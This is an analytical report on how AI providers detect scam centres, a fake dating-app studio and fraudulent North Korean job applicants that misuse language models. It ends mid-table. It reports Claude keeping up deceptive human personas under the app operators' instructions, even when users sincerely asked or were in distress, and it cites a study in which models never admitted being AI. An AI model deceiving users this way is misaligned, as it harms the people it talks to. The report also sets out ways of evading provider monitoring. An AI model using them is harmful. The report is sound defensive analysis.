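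The best evidence was often text that passed through ChatGPT, but it was seldom the kind of message people forward to warn one another. A classifier trained on well-known scam texts might miss it. For example, a table of names, staff and amounts in rupiah looks like a sales report unless the software can identify what the amounts are for.

### When the records are false

Employees can exaggerate in internal records, because they write many of them to please a superior. For example, the staff of a Russian influence operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Some of their claims checked out. They said they had tricked Peruvian schools into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist, and a local outlet had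 reported on one such event.

Other reports were dishonest. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes staff asking the model to find incidents they could take credit for, whether or not they had been involved. OpenAI could not confirm everything the reports claimed.

The records in another influence case were more reliable. In 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, probably from China, whose users had drafted a performance review of their own propaganda campaign. The activity OpenAI found on social media closely matched the procedures described in the review.

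Scam workers have similar reasons to exaggerate. A worker with a quota to meet could report a "kill" value that the victim will never pay, and a supervisor could pass on the inflated total. This is one reason to be cautious about Date Bait's estimated takings of thousands of dollars a day.

An exaggerated report can still be strong evidence of what its writer is doing. If a worker claims that a man will pay 40 million rupiah when he can afford only 10 million, the figure is wrong, but the worker is still trying to defraud him. Such reports are therefore more reliable for deciding whether to ban an account than for estimating how much victims lost.

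### If the office work had stayed elsewhere

A more careful scam centre could keep its victim lists in a spreadsheet and use ChatGPT only to talk to targets. OpenAI would probably still have detected the operators of Wrong Number and False Witness, because its accounts of those cases contain no internal records. The same is true of the two scams that OpenAI described in February 2025. OpenAI reconstructed six steps of a romance-baiting scam from the chats that scammers translated, and it found eight steps in the Urdu-language task scam.

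Date Bait's operators would also have remained exposed, because they used ChatGPT to write the demands for made-up fees. The Myanmar centre is harder to judge because OpenAI says little about its scam messages.

All this concerns accounts that investigators had already found. Without administrative records, those accounts might have attracted less attention. A hypothetical calculation shows how much such records could help. Suppose that 5% of scam accounts contain an unmistakable internal record, such as a list of victims with amounts to extract, and that one in a million other accounts contains something similar. A scam account is then 50,000 times as likely as another account to contain such a record. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a scammer, finding such a record raises the probability of fraud from 0.01% to about 83%.

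Failing to find a record reduces the odds of fraud by only about 5%, because 95% of scam accounts would not have one. A provider that searched for victim lists would rarely be wrong about the accounts it found, but it would miss most scammers.

The odds of a slip rise quickly with the size of the operation. If each account has a 5% chance of containing such a record, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is:

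| Accounts in the network | Chance of at least one revealing record |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 13 | 49% |
| 100 | 99% |

One worker's mistake could expose the whole network if investigators can link that worker's account to the others. A manager could reduce the risk by banning office work on ChatGPT, but would find it harder to control what workers ask privately. The questions about tax and criminal penalties look like personal worries, and trafficked workers have little reason to protect their employer's secrets.

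Managers do consider the risk of being monitored. From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all reported daily use of ChatGPT. Thirty said workers were told to use VPNs. Insiders also described strict orders to avoid Chinese models, for fear of government surveillance. Managers apparently worried less about OpenAI reading the conversations, or thought the convenience was worth the risk.

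Scammers could hide much more by also keeping the sting away from ChatGPT. Many centres already divide the work in a way that would make this easy. The insiders said that junior workers win each victim's trust and then hand the victim over to senior staff, who take the money. The centres do this to avoid mistakes at the most profitable moment. If only the junior workers used a model, its provider would see weeks of friendly conversation and no demand for payment, and Gressel and colleagues warn that it might see no red flags at all.

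OpenAI's published cases contain many demands for money, so some centres use its platform for that stage of the scam. Centres that are careful to keep that stage off the platform would be less likely to appear in a threat report.

Scammers can also divide their work among several companies' models, so that each provider sees only part of it. Administrative records are especially useful because they can describe work done elsewhere. In a case unrelated to scams, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, and OpenAI learned from the reports that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

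Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russian staff were using AI to do less work, and that this "helped get them caught". OpenAI similarly said that using AI at every step made suspected North Korean job applicants more efficient but also increased their exposure. An operator can avoid some of that exposure by using AI less, but loses some of the efficiency.

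A small group of scammers that used ChatGPT only to translate casual conversation, and kept its victim lists and payment demands elsewhere, would be hard to distinguish from a busy translator. OpenAI would probably need a report from WhatsApp, or from someone who had received a message, to recognise the scam.

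## Dating bots whose fraud no single exchange shows

Most of the scammers described so far typed their own requests, which often revealed something about them to the provider. When software sends the requests automatically, the provider may see only the flirting. Anthropic has published two romance cases of this kind. In one, a bot wrote messages for scammers to send, and in the other, dating apps let Claude talk to the customers directly.

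### A Telegram bot for romance scammers

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot whose operators marketed it for romance scams. The bot used several AI models to carry out commands that users typed. The operators advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning the most emotionally intelligent one, and used it to write replies to targets. Other companies' models generated images for fake profiles. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users. Its own messages were mostly in Chinese, but it supported several languages for reaching targets in the United States, Japan and Korea.

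Anthropic's report links to FrankonFraud's *How Super-AI Has Become Scammers ChatGPT*, which describes a Telegram bot channel with over 81,000 members. Many of those members may rarely have used the bot.

Users made their requests in the channel, where outsiders could read them. FrankonFraud's *Super-AI Scammers ChatGPT* (2025) shows people asking for compliments, face swaps and a picture to prove they had been in hospital. One user wanted a Chinese message to a man called Peter translated into English. The writer spoke of missing their conversations, worrying about his blood pressure, admiring his daughter and looking forward to a supermarket trip together. FrankonFraud concludes that scammers use AI much as everyone else does.

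Honest daters make similar requests. According to WTOP News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn’s modern-day Cyrano* (2026), people who use AI for dating most often ask chatbots to draft messages to possible partners and interpret the replies. The hospital picture is harder to explain. But the bot sent image requests to other models, so Anthropic may never have seen them.

The operators' accounts contained a mixture of many people's requests, as a reseller's would. A legitimate service for shy daters could produce a similar mixture. The clearest evidence of fraud was the bot's marketing on Telegram.

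Anthropic says it identified the bot after a lead from an independent researcher. It does not say how it matched the bot to Claude accounts, what those accounts looked like, or whether it banned them. It gives more detail about some other cases in the same report, for example that it used Clio to find a Russian-speaking malware developer.

### More than 20 apps and 4,700 personas

The second case is the dating-app business from the start of this report, in which a studio in China advertised its matches as fully human. Anthropic calls it GTG-15001, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for groups that misuse AI. The studio used Claude to build more than 20 apps and run most of the profiles on them. The apps mainly targeted people in the United States.

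Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per person and 500 per persona.

The apps combined the personas with real workers:

1. A user swiped through profiles, about three-quarters of which were AI personas. The rest belonged to real people whom the studio had recruited by invitation.
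2. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which the user could refill by buying coins.
3. If the match was a persona, Claude wrote the replies and followed a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Its instructions were never to disclose that it was automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls.
4. If the match was a worker, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies. The worker tapped one, which stopped Claude from answering at the same time.
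5. Workers also made live video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince them that the app was genuine. The studio paid for each message, call and follow.

When no worker was available, the software could show a pre-recorded "video". It also generated fake likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

Two customers of Romi, one of the apps, described using it in CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’*. Max Aurel, a logistics worker in Chicago, received a video call from a woman less than a minute after he joined. The call ended after two minutes, and the app prompted him to buy credits to continue. Other profiles then messaged him and replied within about 30 seconds at any time of day. He spent $2 and deleted the app after half a day.

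A construction worker in Texas, whom CNA calls Aurelio Calix, paid $10 for 500 coins, enough for about ten minutes of texting. He later bought a $40 monthly subscription with 2,000 coins, at the same price per coin. The app blocked messages that named Instagram or TikTok. Calix eventually sent all his matches the same message, asking for a date or a video call if they were real people, but every match wanted to stay on the app.

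A woman who was cautious about meeting a stranger could have given any one of those answers. Calix became convinced only because all his matches answered that way, so he too needed a pattern across several conversations. CNA could not verify when either man was talking to AI and when to a worker.

### Who could see what

Each party saw a different part of the business. Some entries in the table come from Anthropic's description, and others are inferences from how the apps worked.

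| Party | What it could see | What it would probably miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, in one exchange | The system prompt and the conversation so far | The app's advertising and the price of coins |
| App user | Profiles, messages, prices and some video calls | Who or what wrote the messages |
| Paid worker | The matched user's messages and three suggested replies | Other users' conversations with personas |
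| Apple and Google | The app as it appeared during review, and the registered developer | Features hidden from reviewers, and private conversations |
| Payment processor | Purchases | What users had been told about their matches |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations across many accounts, and the studio's developer documents | Full payment records and work done by other models |
| Other AI providers | Requests for suggested replies, ratings of faces or edited images | The conversations written by Claude |

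The studio deliberately limited what the app stores could see. Its developer documents described a part of the user interface that became active only during store review. An in-app browser could send payments to outside processors, and the studio could turn this off remotely during review. The studio also gave pieces of code different names in each app to defeat the similarity checks that stores use to link apps.

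Digital Trends' *Looking for love?* reports that Matthew Gore-Kormanik, an outside researcher who examined the apps for The Verge, still found that several of them shared code and servers. NDTV's *Dating App Scams Use Gig Workers, AI Chatbots To Deceive Thousands* describes a video call he received from a match named "Jennifer", which showed only a moving curtain. She later complimented his voice, although his microphone had been off. A user could detect the deception by comparing that message with the call, but someone reading only the message would have had no reason to doubt it.

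Most users would not get such an obvious clue. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam workers discussed in the previous section, also asked 22 volunteers to chat with two partners for a week. The volunteers thought both were human, but one was a language model. They reported trusting the model more, and 46% agreed to its request to install an app, compared with 18% for the human partner. When told that one partner was AI, 20 of the 22 identified it. The study was small and drew mainly on a university population, and the researchers suspect that hindsight made the model's mistakes seem more obvious than they had been.

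### Was the deception really hidden?

Anthropic states that neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any single exchange. This is plausible for the charging, since a conversation about music and children gives no sign that each message costs coins unless the user complains about the price.

The statement is less convincing for the deception. Software normally sends the system prompt with each request, so in every conversation Claude would have had the instruction to hide that it was automated. Some users' messages would also have shown that they thought a human might be answering. If Claude received Calix's message about meeting "if you're a real person", it had the instruction to deceive and evidence that he might be deceived in the same exchange.

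Anthropic could reply that this combination also occurs in honest role-play. A person who has chosen to talk to an artificial girlfriend may want her to stay in character, and may ask whether she is real as part of the game. Claude could not check the app's advertisements to see what the customer had been told. If Anthropic's claim is only that one exchange could not prove deception, it is right, but the exchange could still give grounds for suspicion.

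Some questions are hard to explain as role-play. Gressel and colleagues told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five questions 20 times. In one question, the user said they were uncomfortable with an AI pretending to be human. None of the 300 answers disclosed that it came from an AI. The result does not show how current models behave, but it does show that an exchange can contain a sincere question and a false answer, which goes beyond ordinary flirting.

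In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, including when users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but Claude continued in persona. Anthropic does not publish the reasoning or say how many exchanges it sampled. The harm may have been the deception, or the effect of a romantic persona on a vulnerable person, which could also occur in an honest app. In either case, a provider could search for exchanges in which a model's reasoning contains a concern that its reply does not address.

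The statement about exchanges also seems to cover only the dating conversations. The studio used Claude to build its apps, and a request to write a feature that appears only during store review would look suspicious by itself. Anthropic does not say whether Claude wrote that feature or how investigators obtained the documents describing it. If the documents came from coding sessions, some of the best evidence was in individual exchanges outside the dating conversations.

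Comparing many users' conversations would make them more informative. Suppose users ask whether they are talking to a real person in one of every 100 conversations on an app that is open about using AI, and in one of every ten on a fake dating app. Seeing the question once raises the odds of deception tenfold, but deception may still be unlikely if deceptive apps are rare. Over 1,000 conversations, the honest app would produce about ten such questions and the fake one about 100. Chance would not explain that difference, but an honest app could also produce many such questions if its users enjoyed testing it.

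### A companion app with a similar prompt

Companion apps such as Replika, Nomi and EVA AI openly sell relationships with AI characters. An estimated 100 million people use relationship chatbots, according to Salon's *Big tech wants you to give up on dating humans* (2026). Users choose their character's appearance, personality and backstory, and generally pay a monthly subscription. Some pay more for extra features, such as voice calls in Replika's romantic mode.

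Suppose that one of these companies and the Chinese studio both give Claude this invented prompt: "You are Emma, 34, a nurse who loves hiking. Be affectionate, remember what he tells you and never step out of character." The model could write the same replies for both. The following facts would separate the two businesses:

| Fact | Openly artificial companion | GTG-15001 | Where a provider could look |
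| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the seller says about Emma | She is an AI character | She is a human match | Advertisements, store page |
| How the user meets her | He designs or selects a character | She appears among real people's profiles | The app itself |
| What he thinks he is paying for | Conversation with software | A chance to meet someone | Advertisements, his messages and complaints |
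| How the app handles his doubts | It has no need to hide that Emma is AI | It tracks his suspicion and offers staged proof | Developer documents, tests of the app |

The method of payment is much less useful. As Digital Trends notes, charging for conversation is not fraudulent in itself, and Romi sold subscriptions too. The instruction to stay in character is also weak evidence, because an honest business could use it as well as a fraudulent one. Whether the customer knows that Emma is artificial matters most, and a provider can often learn this more easily from the app's store page than from thousands of messages.

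The provider can do that only if it knows which app is sending the requests. An honest company can name its app, but the studio obtained Claude through resellers, whose account details would not have identified the studio.

People who accept these facts disagree about what to call the business. Anthropic classed it as fraud. Ma Rui, a technology analyst who spoke to CNA, distinguished apps that keep people paying to chat from scams that take someone's retirement savings. Brian Hanley of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance was especially troubled that the deception was part of the product. The two Romi users each lost no more than the price of a subscription, but both had wanted to talk to a real person.

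The size of the losses does not settle the legal question. Chinese dating apps sold messages for coins before AI wrote them, and agencies recruited women to chat for a commission. CNA reports that a court in Henan jailed one such worker for a year and three months in 2025. The worker had used a false name, age and marital status, and had held out the prospect of marriage to keep a man paying. He spent 39,327 yuan, about $5,500, through repeated top-ups. The court treated the false identity and false promise as fraud even though the man was talking to a human. A US court would apply different law to GTG-15001, but the case shows why the use of AI cannot be the only test for fraud.

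Gressel and colleagues recommend stronger requirements for models to disclose that they are AI. A rule that Claude must answer truthfully when a user sincerely asks whether it is an AI would do little harm to an honest companion app but would make it much harder for a fake dating app to keep its customers. Romi already blocked messages that mentioned other social networks, and its operators could try to get round the rule by also blocking questions about bots or passing them to a human worker.

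### Catching the accounts without noticing the dates

Anthropic banned the accounts it attributed to the studio, including a fleet of throwaway accounts and others that employees held directly. It also warned the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. Most of the accounts came through Chinese proxy networks, which Anthropic's general checks for account abuse often catch.

Those checks can remove an account without any finding about dating, and they could equally remove a Chinese developer running an honest companion app.

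NDTV reports that Anthropic found the network after noticing one account making unusually many requests a day. Anthropic's report does not mention this. If NDTV is right, heavy use prompted the investigation, and investigators identified the fraud later by examining what the account was for. Heavy use alone would not distinguish the studio from a popular companion app, and the studio could have hidden its heavy use by spreading the requests over more accounts.

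The employees' own accounts may have revealed more than the throwaway accounts used for the personas. People building an app have to discuss its payments, servers and store listings, while a persona's messages may cover only everyday topics such as hiking. Anthropic does not say which accounts supplied the evidence.

A ban based only on proxy use would have cut off some of the personas, but the studio could have replaced the accounts or switched to another model. Because Anthropic worked out what the accounts were for, it could give Apple and Google the publishers' identities and details of how the apps evaded review. Several apps still stayed in the stores for months after Anthropic discovered the network, according to Digital Trends. Kira was still on Google Play on September 17, 2026, a week after Anthropic published the case.

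## Fraudulent job applicants

Fraudulent job applicants lie about their name, work history and country, but an employer that hires one may well get the code it pays for. Customers of the fake dating apps, by contrast, paid for human company and mostly got software. Once hired, fraudulent applicants mostly ask a model for help with programming, so their requests can look even more ordinary than a romance scammer's.

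In the best-documented scheme, North Korean workers take remote technology jobs at foreign companies under false identities and hand over much of their pay to their government. The money helps fund the country's missile programme, in breach of international sanctions. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that such operations bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some workers also steal an employer's data and demand a ransom for not publishing it, according to The Hacker News' *OFAC Sanctions DPRK IT Worker Network Funding WMD Programs* (2026).

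### From an invented name to a salary

The worker first needs an identity. Mediafax's *Microsoft susține că agenți nord-coreeni folosesc inteligența artificială pentru a păcăli firmele* gives two of Microsoft's examples of requests at this stage, one for a list of 100 Greek names and one for a list of email address formats for the name Jane Doe. A novelist or a software tester could make either request for legitimate reasons.

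Anthropic's simulated examples of what the workers typed include some odder requests. In one set, a user asks which country the name Isabella Martinez comes from, which country the University of Technology Sydney is in, and what an Australian phone number looks like. In another example, a user asks whether the University of Manchester teaches computer science, which a real graduate would already know, then requests a career summary for someone with a master's degree in software engineering from there.

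The application itself is much harder to tell from an honest one. Microsoft found that workers collect the skills listed in job adverts on sites such as Upwork and use them to write stronger applications, as careers advisers tell everyone to do. In February 2025 OpenAI described users who tailored résumés and cover letters to particular adverts, and also invented people to give the applicants references and recommend them for jobs. But an honest applicant might draft a reference for a busy former manager to sign. The text could be identical, and the provider could not easily tell whether the manager exists.

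During interviews, the users in OpenAI's case appeared to ask ChatGPT for answers to technical and behavioural questions. Candidates practising for an interview, or cheating in one under their real names, would ask the same questions. OpenAI did not see the users try its speech-to-speech tools. Microsoft says workers have used voice-changing software to disguise their accents and an app called Face Swap to put their own faces on stolen identity documents. A company that provides only a text model would not see workers using these tools.

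After they appeared to have been hired, OpenAI's users wrote code, fixed faults and drafted messages to colleagues. They also asked for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls, worked irregular hours or logged in from countries their employer did not allow. Many honest employees also dislike video calls, and an employee secretly working abroad might need an excuse for the login, which would break the employer's rules but not make them an impostor.

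AI providers see the least of the final stage, when the money goes to the regime, because little of it needs a language model. Google found that workers in Europe took payment in cryptocurrency and through the transfer services TransferWise and Payoneer. In March 2026 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the head of a Vietnamese company that had converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans over two years. The Treasury also named a man who allegedly let a North Korean use his identity to open bank accounts.

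### Core operators and contractors

OpenAI banned dozens of accounts in the February 2025 case. Some users had written social media posts to recruit people who would lend their identities for background checks or keep company laptops at home. OpenAI thought one post was meant to recruit Americans who would not know what they were supporting.

The laptops help the worker appear to be in the right country:

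1. The employer sends a laptop to the home address of its supposed American employee.
2. A helper who lives there plugs it in and connects it to the internet.
3. The real worker controls the laptop from abroad, and the employer sees a connection from an American home.

OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (June 2025) describes later campaigns with more automation and a clearer division of labour. OpenAI distinguished two probable types of user. The first, which it called core operators, ran scripts that combined job descriptions, skill templates and profiles of invented people to produce one résumé after another. The scripts also kept each persona's education, work history and references consistent. These users also asked how to build tools for tracking applications, and wrote what looked like job adverts for contractors in several parts of the world.

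The core operators also researched tools for remote work. They asked about Tailscale, which joins distant computers into a private network, and about OBS Studio and vdo.ninja, which can feed prepared or remote video into a call. They also asked about HDMI capture, which copies a computer's screen through its display cable and could let someone watch a work laptop without installing software that the employer might notice. Teachers, streamers and IT departments use all of these tools, but the operators also asked how to hide a company laptop's location and evade its security software.

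The second group appeared to be contractors. They used ChatGPT to answer application questions and complete coding assignments, and some may have operated equipment in the United States. There were also signs that people in Africa were posing as applicants. The contractors drafted what looked like messages to the core operators, asking about their pay and the personas they were using to apply. Like the victim reports from Date Bait, these messages are administrative, and no employer would receive them. They may be the most revealing text in the case, because an honest job seeker has no reason to ask someone else about the identity they are applying under.

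OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. It connected them with North Korea because they behaved like the workers in published cases. That is reasonable evidence, but other people who had copied the method would behave the same way, and the use of contractors makes nationality even less certain. OpenAI is also careful about the fraud, describing applications that "may be fraudulent". It could ban the accounts without establishing nationality, because inventing referees and disguising the location of a company laptop are deceptive whoever does them.

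OpenAI also could not determine whether the June campaigns had succeeded. An employer could confirm that it had hired one of the personas only if it knew which employee to check.

### Mostly ordinary code

Anthropic's August 2025 case has the most detailed breakdown of how such workers use a model.

| Use of Claude | Share of activity |
| --- | --- |
| Frontend development (the parts of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
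| Programming and scripting, often in Python | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Backend development (servers and the systems behind an app) | 3% |

The three kinds of coding make up 90% of the total. Anthropic separately says about 80% of the workers' use was consistent with having a job. If both figures cover the same activity, at least a tenth of it was coding for some other purpose, perhaps to pass employers' tests or build sample projects to show employers.

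The breakdown has no category for inventing identities, writing résumés or emailing colleagues, although Anthropic describes the workers doing all three. Those requests may have been too rare to list, or Anthropic may have counted them in another category. Either way, a classifier built to detect job applications would have found little to flag in most of this activity.

A human reviewer can easily miss rare requests. Suppose one request in 200 from a fraudulent applicant's account mentions a second identity or a cover story. A reviewer who reads 20 requests at random has about a 10% chance of seeing such a request. Software that summarises every exchange would have a better chance.

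Anthropic found many of these accounts through public reporting on the scheme, then more through information exchanged privately with other organisations. It later improved its tools for comparing such outside information with activity on its own platform.

The outside information may also explain why Anthropic calls the workers North Korean without OpenAI's caveats, since the attribution could have come with it. Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to check the attribution.

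### How much did the workers depend on Claude?

Anthropic claims that the workers could not write code, fix faults or communicate professionally without Claude. Its simulated examples include questions about how to check whether the programming language Go is installed, how to use Outlook, and what a smiley face means. One user asked what a colleague's message about the first picnic of the season meant. According to Anthropic, North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, and AI has removed that bottleneck.

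The examples are good evidence that some workers were struggling, but weaker evidence that they were helpless, because Anthropic sees only the tasks people bring to Claude. If a programmer wrote the easy parts alone, Anthropic would have no record of it. A newly arrived immigrant might well ask about the picnic, and many competent programmers ask a model to write code they could write themselves.

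The gap between what a user claims and what they ask may be more useful for detecting fraud than their level of skill. It is suspicious if a user writes a résumé for a senior engineer with ten years' experience and then asks how to install the basic tools of the job. The user could still be an otherwise honest person who exaggerated on a résumé under their own name. A worker could also hide the gap by using one account to apply and another to do the work.

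### The scheme on Gemini, and new evidence in 2026

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) includes North Korean groups among the government-backed users of Gemini. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Abuse Gemini AI Tool*, these groups supported the worker scheme by looking up jobs on LinkedIn, checking average salaries and turning job adverts into cover letters, which almost any job seeker might also do.

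In a passage quoted by National Law Review, Google concluded only that these activities "would likely support" efforts to place secret workers in Western companies. A cover letter could not have shown that its writer worked for North Korea, so Google probably identified the users from other evidence first and then interpreted their job searches in that light.

Messages that look like a fake employee's cover stories may have another purpose. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a North Korean group that had Gemini write excuses about work and requests to reschedule meetings, both in Spanish. The group steals cryptocurrency, and Google thought the messages were probably meant to help it deceive its targets. In May 2026, Google observed that malicious users most often use models for the same things as everyone else, such as research and help with problems.

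Some of the best evidence from 2026 comes from outside the AI companies. The security company Group-IB started with some developer profiles and compared them with other accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with portfolio sites, résumés and contact details. It found that developers who seemed unconnected were part of an organised system for creating personas and applying for jobs. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *개발자 지원합니다”···알고보니 북한 IT 인력의 위장 취업* reports that the operators reused personas by keeping the technical profile and changing personal details. Group-IB also found stores of forged documents, application templates, AI-written answers and account logins. The activity ran from at least 2021 until March 2026.

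Microsoft said it had blocked 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts belonging to fake North Korean IT workers in 2025. Its *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (October 2026) reported that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI, though some had adopted it more than others.

The scheme still needs people and equipment in the target country. *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* (Reddy, 2026) reports that in the same month, US prosecutors charged 14 people with helping North Korean workers get jobs at American companies. Authorities arrested two people and seized 187 computer devices. A helper who only plugs in laptops may never use an AI model, in which case OpenAI and Anthropic would have no activity to detect.

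### When the recruiter is the fraud

Fraudsters also pose as recruiters to deceive people looking for work. In March 2025 Anthropic described scammers who posed as hiring managers at real companies and approached job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe. They gave Claude messages in poor English and asked it to rewrite them as a native speaker would. Anthropic had not confirmed any victims.

A genuine recruiter who speaks English as a second language could make the same request. A claim to work for a particular company is easier to check, because the company can confirm whether it employs the person. Fake applicants also name past employers, but a provider would have to notice the false claim among weeks of coding work. Task scams begin with similar offers of work.

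North Korean groups also pose as recruiters. In a campaign that security researchers call Contagious Interview, they send software developers fake job offers and coding tests that contain malware. The campaign had more than 140 victims worldwide, according to outside research that Anthropic cites. In October 2024, the group behind it opened four accounts with Anthropic. Automated checks banned two of them before anyone sent a request, and the group then abandoned the other two.

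Anthropic says the group used network addresses and website domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already linked to North Korea. There were no conversations, so the detection cannot have relied on them. Matching accounts against known addresses and domains is fast and doesn't require judging what a message means, but it works only when attackers reuse something that investigators already know about.

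Another group, UNC2970, often impersonates corporate recruiters. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC2970 had used Gemini to research defence and cybersecurity companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries. Google noted that this was hard to distinguish from routine professional research. It also closely resembles the salary research that Google had linked to fake applicants a year earlier, so the same question can come from a real applicant, a fake applicant or a fake recruiter.

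Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* describes a newer case from November 2026. A suspected North Korean group created recruiter profiles with AI-generated images and approached cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. It sent its targets to fake meeting websites, which prompted them to run code that could give the attackers access to their computers. This kind of fraud may do harm within minutes of the supposed interview, so a provider may have far less history to examine than it would for a fake employee, who may stay for months.

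### Honest people who apply for hundreds of jobs

Honest and fraudulent applicants may produce the same number of résumés, so a count would not separate them. A graduate who applies for 300 jobs may want a different version of a résumé for each, and may write a script to produce them. A fraudster who applies for 30 jobs under each of ten names also needs 300. The graduate's versions all have the same name, degree and past employers, while the fraudster's have ten names.

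Résumés under many names do not prove fraud either, because professional résumé writers have many clients. The table lists what one would expect from each kind of user. These expectations come from reasoning, and none of the three providers has published a test of these signs on honest accounts.

| | Graduate applying widely | Résumé-writing service | Operator with several personas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
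| Names | One | One for each client | Several |
| Work histories | One, reworded for each job | Different for each client | Similar skills under different names |
| Basic facts about the applicant | Already known | Supplied by the client | Sometimes invented during the conversation |
| Interviews | Practice for one person | Perhaps some coaching | Answers for several personas |
| After someone gets the job | Work for one employer | Nothing | Work under a persona's name, perhaps for several employers |
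| Company laptop | Used by the employee | None | Kept by a helper and controlled from elsewhere |

The second row is based on Group-IB's finding that operators keep a persona's technical profile and change the personal details. A résumé service might have two clients with similar careers, but would rarely have ten with the same projects in the same order. A provider could compare résumés within an account, or across accounts it has already linked, to find this kind of repetition. It would have to allow for similarities that come from popular templates or from the model, which tends to produce similar phrases for different people.

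The later rows are useful because they connect stages that honest users usually keep apart. A résumé writer does not normally attend the client's interview, then do the client's job and ask how to disguise the location of the client's laptop. Each request could be innocent alone, but together they are harder to explain. A person who secretly holds two remote jobs may show some of the same signs, such as working for several employers, keeping a laptop awake with software that moves the mouse and inventing excuses for missed meetings. This person may be deceiving both employers about the hours they work, but they have a single identity and do not need invented referees.

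An operator can remove many of these signs by giving each persona a separate account and never discussing the arrangements on any of those accounts. A worker with one stolen identity and one job would show an AI provider even fewer signs, because he would look like a programmer asking for help with code. The employer may have better evidence. The security company LevelBlue described an organisation that hired a remote worker on August 15, 2025 to handle its customer data and dismissed him ten days later, after repeated logins from China.

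## Bans, returning users and mistakes

An AI provider that catches a fake worker can ban his account, but he may open another the same day, and the rest of his team may still have theirs. The provider may also ban the wrong person.

### What follows a finding of fraud

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings, restricted access and bans as penalties. OpenAI considers the severity of the violation and the user's record when choosing among them. In a filing for 2024, OpenAI described software that recorded each account's violations and warned users that they might lose access. Trained staff typically reviewed the individual violations that could lead to a ban.

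Warnings make sense for users who may have misread the rules, but a warning could prompt a scam centre to move its work elsewhere. In its account of the Poipet case, OpenAI mentions bans but no warnings.

Investigators who find one account in a network must also decide when to ban it. Banning it at once interrupts that user's scams but alerts the rest of the group, while waiting to map the network lets the group keep writing to victims. Anthropic (2025) says it banned the fake North Korean workers' accounts immediately.

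A provider can then use the case to look for similar ones. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) reports that Anthropic responded to a data-extortion campaign by building a tailored classifier and a method for discovering similar activity. Such a classifier may recognise the same scheme under new names, but it may also learn details specific to one group. For example, a classifier built from Wrong Number might flag offers of paid TikTok likes but miss a task scam about hotel reviews.

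In the Poipet case, OpenAI also shared indicators with other companies and with authorities, and took unspecified steps to make it harder for the group to return. Sharing may hurt scammers more than the ban does, because a scammer who loses a ChatGPT account can quickly get translations elsewhere without his targets noticing. By contrast, when WhatsApp banned a scam's investment groups, the scammers had to make up an excuse for their targets.

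Sharing information about suspected fraud between companies can also spread mistakes. If a provider wrongly links a translator's email address to a scam and tells other companies, she could lose several accounts, and a successful appeal to one company would not restore her accounts with the others.

### What returning scammers change

Large scam centres often try to restart after a ban and change some of their behaviour, according to OpenAI's October 2025 report. Some Cambodian groups told ChatGPT to remove em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI thought the groups might be responding to its bans or to online discussion of such signs.

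Removing dashes may fool the recipient, but OpenAI can still see the instruction to remove them. That instruction is poor evidence of fraud, because many honest users also don't want their emails to look machine-written.

The best-documented return of a banned user is in one of Anthropic's biology cases. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. OpenAI gives no comparable dates for scam centres and does not say how many return.

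The table estimates how hard various signals are to change, based on the cases described so far.

| Signal | Cost of changing it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punctuation and tone | Almost none | One instruction to the model is enough |
| Email address or VPN server | Very low | Replacements are cheap and plentiful |
| Payment card or verified identity | Low to moderate | Brokers can supply them, but each new account takes some money or effort |
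| Name of a fake firm | Moderate | The group needs a new website and documents, and current victims know the old name |
| Languages used | High | The group must serve its existing staff and targets |
| Demand for money | Cannot be dropped | The scam needs it, though the group can write it without the model |

Signals that are hard to change are better for recognising a group that has returned, but honest people share many of them. For example, many people translate between Chinese and Indonesian every day. An email address identifies an account far more precisely, but a scammer can replace it in a minute. A provider therefore needs to look for combinations of signals, such as the same language pair and the same sequence of paid "missions", which a group could change only by retraining its staff.

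### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) covers the second half of 2024, the earliest period for which the company has published totals. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page about account bans, also gives the appeal figures for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
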